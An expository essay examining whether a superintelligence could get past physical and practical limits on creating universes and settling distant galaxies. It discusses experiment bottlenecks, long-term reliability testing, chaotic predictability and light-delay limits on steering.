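A civilization limited by this universe could try to make another. In 1987, Edward Farhi and Alan Guth asked whether this could happen in a laboratory. Guth had earlier proposed inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Some theories of inflation allow a false vacuum, a state of space with enough energy to drive such expansion. A small region of false vacuum might be enough to start a new universe.

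The new universe would create its own space and pinch off from ours, so it would not push ours aside. Seen from the laboratory, the region would collapse into a black hole. Farhi and Guth found that, unless negative energy is available, general relativity requires a region that will grow into a universe to begin at a singularity, where the equations break down, and no laboratory could supply one. Guth and others later suggested that a small region might get around this requirement by quantum tunnelling, but checking this properly would take a theory of quantum gravity.

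Makers who succeeded in creating a new universe could not use it. The black hole's horizon would keep energy and messages from coming back, and the passage would close before anybody could cross it. The makers would not know whether the new universe had survived. Like settlements beyond contact, it could matter only to makers who cared about what happened there for its own sake.

### Physics that nobody has discovered

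All these objections come from physics as people understand it in 2026. Perhaps a superintelligence would find them wrong. This argument has four premises: present physics is incomplete, a superintelligence would complete it, the complete theory would permit something that now looks impossible, and builders would have the resources to do it.

In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to fill the solar system in the 22nd century and then spread outwards. He said the spread would be slow if the speed of light is a real barrier, but that if there are shortcuts, such as wormholes, supremely intelligent beings would find and master them. He calculated that computing power growing a thousandfold every decade would increase by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years, enough to saturate the universe. Kurzweil stressed that getting round the speed of light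 was a conjecture, and he understood that entanglement transmits only randomness.

Kurzweil's claim that intelligence will find any shortcut that exists is reasonable, though finding one may take experiments as well as thought. But the claim gives no reason to think that a shortcut exists, and the absence of any sign of other civilizations is some evidence against one. If light speed is a limit, we can explain that absence by supposing only that we are early compared with civilizations near enough to have reached us. But if shortcuts led everywhere, visitors could have come from any part of the universe. Kurzweil accepts that we see no other civilizations and concludes that we are in the lead. If there are such shortcuts, his explanation works only if nobody anywhere in a possibly infinite universe has found one and used it to come here.

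The history of physics gives mixed evidence about whether new theories will remove today's limits. Einstein replaced Newton's explanation of gravity, but Newton's equations still guide spacecraft, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever the old one passed its tests. Relativity also added a speed limit that Newton's physics lacked. Conclusions drawn beyond the tested range have done much worse. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could shine for only some tens of millions of years. He was right that energy is conserved, but he did not know about nuclear fusion. In a smaller example, special relativity seemed to show that a round trip to a star at distance $D$ must take at least $2D/c$. Alcubierre's work showed that this minimum does not hold in every geometry general relativity allows, even though nothing overtakes light locally.

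New physics is therefore more likely to reveal an unexpected resource or a gap in a long chain of reasoning than to abolish a well-tested law. On that basis, the main limits run from the least exposed to the most:

| Limit | Evidence for it | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing overtakes light locally | Many precise tests of relativity | A failure of relativity in untested conditions |
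| The second law, including the Landauer limit | Experiments, and the statistics of huge numbers of particles | Hardly anything, though new stores of energy would ease it |
| No messages by entanglement | Quantum mechanics, which has passed every test so far | A small error in its basic rules |
| No large supply of negative energy | The behaviour of known matter and fields | An unknown field, or new effects of quantum gravity |
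| A lowest temperature for space | A prediction that nobody has tested | Quantum gravity, or dark energy that fades |
| The edge of the affectable universe | The assumption that dark energy stays constant | Better measurements of dark energy |

Quantum gravity could change the lower rows a great deal without affecting most engineering. Solar collectors, launchers and radiators would work at energies and sizes where physicists have already tested the relevant laws, and a theory that replaced those laws near the Planck length would have to give almost the same results for these machines. Dark energy is different because it already dominates at the largest distances and nobody knows what it is. A discovery about it could also worsen the outlook, for instance by showing that a Big Rip lies ahead.

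## What greater intelligence can and cannot replace

Under the known laws of physics, most of the remaining obstacles to these projects are practical. The projects need machines that nobody has designed, tested or mass-produced. People who expect a superintelligence to supply those machines assume that anyone with the right knowledge can build whatever physics permits, that a superintelligence could gain that knowledge, and that it would have enough time and resources to use it.

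Bostrom has defended the first premise in a general form. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarizes his view that a civilization that continues its scientific and technological work will eventually gain every capability that physical law allows. He proposed this in several works, including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His book *Superintelligence* goes further. It argues that a single decision-maker with no rivals could find a reliable route to re-engineering much of the reachable universe, even with only the intelligence and technology of present-day humanity, if it were patient and took care to avoid extinction. If he is right, these projects depend more on patience and safety than on exceptional intelligence, and a superintelligence would mainly finish them sooner.

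Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the second premise in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that machines could come close to the physical limits wherever human brains fall short of them, and that physics may allow minds that think millions or billions of times faster than ours.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his site The Technium, he argues that science depends on experiments, and that experiments take time however fast the scientist thinks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that in many systems, small errors grow so fast that no mind could predict the outcome for long.

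### From permitted to buildable

Physical law determines which arrangements of matter can exist, but a builder also needs a series of steps that turns what exists now into the desired arrangement. A stone arch stands once its last stone is in place, but at every earlier stage it would fall without a scaffold. A superintelligence should be much better than people at finding such steps, but it cannot find a workable series if none exists. The warp shell made of ordinary matter may be an extreme example. Even if Einstein's equations allow it to coast at a constant speed, nobody knows of any process that would get it moving.

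The molecular assembler, the smallest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, has a similar problem. Making the first tool that can place single atoms seems to require already having one. Living cells may offer a way to make it, because they build proteins with every atom in its place.

Armstrong and Sandberg defend their plan by pointing out that most of its steps have alternatives. If each of a project's ten steps has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 35 percent. With two independent ways to do each step, that chance rises to 90 percent. But the alternatives have to be independent. A shield and a slower flight are separate ways to limit damage from dust, whereas every version of the probe needs machinery that still works after the journey.

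Bostrom's conjecture also sets no deadline, so no failure so far can refute it, but projects beyond the Local Group do have a deadline. The first premise is most convincing for things that already work on a smaller scale, such as mirrors and solar collectors, and least convincing for machines with no working precedent.

### Thought against experiment

Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on living cells run at the cells' own pace. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

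Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. If a share $p$ of a job's time goes on something that becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

A car ten times faster than the horse therefore makes the trip only 2.5 times faster. By the same formula, if researchers thought 10,000 times faster, a research programme that is nine tenths thinking and one tenth waiting for results would finish in about a tenth of the time.

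One reply to Kelly is that better thinking also reduces the time spent waiting for experiments. Researchers can find the answer in old data, run many rough tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. The Human Genome Project used better methods to map most of the genome in its last two years, and it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget.

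Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Einstein. His general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers had good reason to accept it before astronomers tested it at the eclipse of 1919. This is a good example of getting more out of old data by thinking, though astronomers had spent generations collecting those data. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse, not eight years before it as Yudkowsky and Soares say. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and a test then would have exposed the mistake.

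Kelly's claim that thought alone yields nothing new is too strong, but he is right that thought needs data. In his essay he mocks the idea that an AI might solve protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, after training on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over decades.

A simulation can replace an experiment if the builders know the relevant laws and starting conditions and have enough computing power. They could calculate the temperature of a radiator or the stress in a shell this way. They would have to measure how much dust lies on the route to a particular galaxy or what a particular asteroid contains, because the laws of physics allow many answers.

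Nobody has tested dust impacts near the speed of light, and it is less clear whether intelligence could replace those tests. Accelerators routinely collide single atomic nuclei at higher speeds, so a superintelligence might work out the damage to a whole shield from what physicists already know about those collisions. It would still want to test its prediction before launching billions of probes.

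### AI in laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have begun to direct laboratory work. In May 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had proposed a glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, planned the tests and analysed the data. People carried out the tests on cells, not patients. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through more than 36,000 reactions and reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent.

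Both results support the view that a machine can save time by running many cheap tests and learning from them, but we can conclude little from them about superintelligence. The systems were far less capable than a superintelligence would be, so a superintelligence might succeed where they failed. They succeeded on tasks that gave answers within days or weeks, using equipment that people had built. Designing a machine whose faults might take a billion years to appear is a very different task.

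### Testing a machine for a billion years

The two Voyagers, the oldest working spacecraft, left Earth in 1977. A billion years is about 20 million times as long as they have lasted.

Random failures are easier to test for than this suggests. If $N$ copies of a machine run for $t$ years without a failure, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below $3/(Nt)$ a year. Running six billion copies for ten years without a failure would give the builder the same confidence that each copy has at least a 95 percent chance of lasting a billion years. At 30 grams each, the copies would weigh 180,000 tonnes in total, which is very little for a civilization that can take a planet apart.

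This calculation assumes that a machine is as likely to fail in its first year as in its billionth. A seal that always cracks after 200 million years would pass the test every time. Engineers often look for slow ageing by heating parts, because many chemical changes have to cross an energy barrier $E$ and do so more often at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature from $T_1$ to $T_2$ speeds up such a change by a factor of

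$$\exp\!\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right],$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Fitting a billion years into ten requires a factor of 100 million. For a part meant to run at 300 kelvin and a barrier of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, typical of changes in solids, heating it to 573 kelvin is enough. If the barrier is half as high, the part would have to reach 6,300 kelvin, which would vaporize it. Heat does not speed up radioactive decay at all.

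Some of the necessary tests have already happened in nature. Zircon crystals on Earth have survived for 4.4 billion years, so a well-chosen solid can outlast the flight. But their survival doesn't show that an engine could restart after that long.

A superintelligence might do better not to depend on such tests. Its probes could stop often for repairs, or it could send several different designs to each galaxy. If each of five designs had a 50 percent chance of a hidden fatal flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this approach when experiments are expensive, and cite the GPS satellites, whose builders prepared for Einstein's theory to be right or wrong. However, one mind would have designed all five probes and might have made the same mistaken assumption in each.

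### Thinking, building and travelling

The third premise combines several kinds of time, and faster thinking shortens only one of them directly. Suppose that designing all the machines would take people a thousand years:

| Stage | People | A mind 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the machines | 1,000 years | 5 weeks |
| Building the swarm, on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule | 31 years | 31 years |
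| Flying a billion light-years at half the speed of light | 2.2 billion years | 2.2 billion years |

Faster thinking would allow the swarm to be finished almost a thousand years sooner, but would hardly change when the probes arrived. Better ideas could shorten the journey itself. An engine that allowed flight at 99 percent of light speed would cut it to just over a billion years, but no idea could cut it much further because nothing can travel faster than light.

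Better designs could also speed up building, but mines, transport and every supplier would have to speed up too. The Nautilus article *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert.

These delays matter a great deal to people alive today but very little to a project lasting billions of years. The Sun could supply the energy, and even a slow start would leave nearly all of the currently reachable galaxies within range. The third premise is therefore the safest of the three in terms of time and resources, provided that the superintelligence gets its first factories and survives long enough to use them.

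### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even a builder with all the necessary knowledge would have to deal with events that nobody could foresee. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting conditions grows exponentially, so after a time $t$ it is about

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\,e^{t/\tau}.$$

The Lyapunov time $\tau$ is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the solar system. Laskar calculates that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow to 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years, it would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

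Laskar rounds the growth to a factor of ten every 10 million years. The unrounded time is $5 \times \ln 10$, or 11.5 million years. Measuring the Earth's position ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only 11.5 million years, however long it already was. The following times use the unrounded rate:

| Error in the Earth's starting position | Time until it reaches 150 million kilometres |
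|---|---|
| 15 metres | 115 million years |
| 1.5 metres | 127 million years |
| The width of an atom | 244 million years |
| The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 529 million years |

Even a starting error as small as the Planck length would ruin the forecast in about a tenth of the Sun's remaining lifetime. More intelligence would not help, because the missing information is about the starting conditions.

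Real forecasts fail sooner. In *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate and the Solar System's Orbital Evolution* (2024), Kaib and Raymond simulated 100 copies of the solar system whose starting positions differed by no more than 2 centimetres. They ran the copies back in time and measured how far back the calculated shape of the Earth's orbit stayed reliable. With only the Sun, the planets and Pluto, the limit was 77 million years. Adding five large asteroids reduced it to 67 million, and adding passing stars as well reduced it to 62 million. The stars affect the Earth's orbit mainly by disturbing the giant planets, whose gravity then acts on the Earth.

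To predict the Earth's orbit, a superintelligence would therefore have to measure the neighbouring stars too. One of them, HD 7977, passed the Sun 2.8 million years ago, probably at about 13,200 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. There is a 5 percent chance that it came within 3,900 times that distance, in which case the period over which the Earth's orbit can be reliably calculated shrinks to 58 million years. Only better measurements of the star can show how close it came. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) warns that forecasts that leave out such stars may be incomplete.

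Some systems are even harder to predict. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) simulated three black holes falling towards each other from rest. Up to 5 percent of these systems were so sensitive that predicting them would require precision finer than the Planck length. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) put the share at 30 percent for black holes with more orbital motion and about half for three grains of dust. Builders who wanted to throw stars out of a galaxy by steering them past each other would have to avoid long encounters of this kind.

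Even when chaos prevents a definite forecast, it is sometimes possible to estimate the odds. Astronomers cannot say whether Mercury will hit Venus or the Sun before the Sun dies, but they estimate the chance at about 1 percent. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might predict such odds better than people can, but add that in some chaotic systems the odds themselves change unpredictably.

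### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger (2023) illustrates the limits of prediction with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three disks. With disks 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart, an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, enough for the ball to miss a disk. He concludes that even a superintelligence could not keep the ball between the disks for more than 12 bounces.

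Good pinball players do not need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger himself notes that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. In a comment on the forum copy of his article, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader argues that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple control systems can hold it in place because they react quickly. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also argues that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not plan either.

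Steering a system can greatly reduce how far ahead its builders must predict it, as the Earth's orbit shows. Suppose builders can measure the Earth's position to within 15 metres and correct its course whenever the error reaches 150 metres. At Laskar's growth rate, they would need to make a correction once every 11.5 million years, or about 430 times before the Sun dies. Each time, changing the Earth's speed by less than two trillionths of a metre a second would move it 150 metres along its orbit within a million years. Without corrections, they would have to get its starting position right to within about 10⁻⁴³² metres to achieve the same result.

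Laskar's own work shows how much small changes can alter an orbit. He simulated the planets for 500 million years at a time, tried shifts of 15 metres, and kept whichever version stretched Mercury's orbit most. After 13 rounds, Mercury could hit Venus. Builders could use equally small shifts to keep the two planets apart, but they would have to make more frequent corrections, each based on a forecast short enough to trust. Laskar chose each shift after seeing where it led in the simulation, and nobody can foresee the real planets' positions 500 million years ahead.

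### Where light delay defeats steering

Steering requires news of the error to reach the controller and a correction to come back before the error grows too large. If the controller is at distance $d$, the error grows during one round trip by a factor of

$$e^{2d/c\tau}.$$

If a pinball moved at a metre a second between disks 5 centimetres apart, a player on the Moon would respond about 50 bounces too late. Errors in the planets' orbits grow much more slowly. A controller on the far side of the Milky Way could keep the Earth on course, because errors would grow by only about 4 percent during a signal's 200,000-year round trip. For a controller in Andromeda, they would grow 2.7-fold, which is still manageable. For one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, they would grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, and no correction based on such old information would work.

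Most failures in a distant settlement would happen much faster than planets drift. Collectors on random orbits around a star would start to collide within about two weeks, so a controller at even the nearest star would respond years too late. Builders would therefore have to put a capable mind in every settlement. That mind could handle local emergencies, but it could do nothing while switched off for the flight, and it might not recognize a fault in its own goals. In 2024 engineers restored communication with Voyager 1 by moving software away from a failed memory chip, waiting nearly two days for each reply, but most intergalactic settlements could never get a reply from home.

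Launching in stages would restore some feedback. A trial probe sent at half the speed of light to NGC 300, 6 million light-years away, would arrive after 12 million years, and its report would reach home 6 million years later. Waiting for it would put about a third of 1 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range. The builders could then correct any fault that had appeared on the way, but the trial could not reveal one that takes a billion years to develop.
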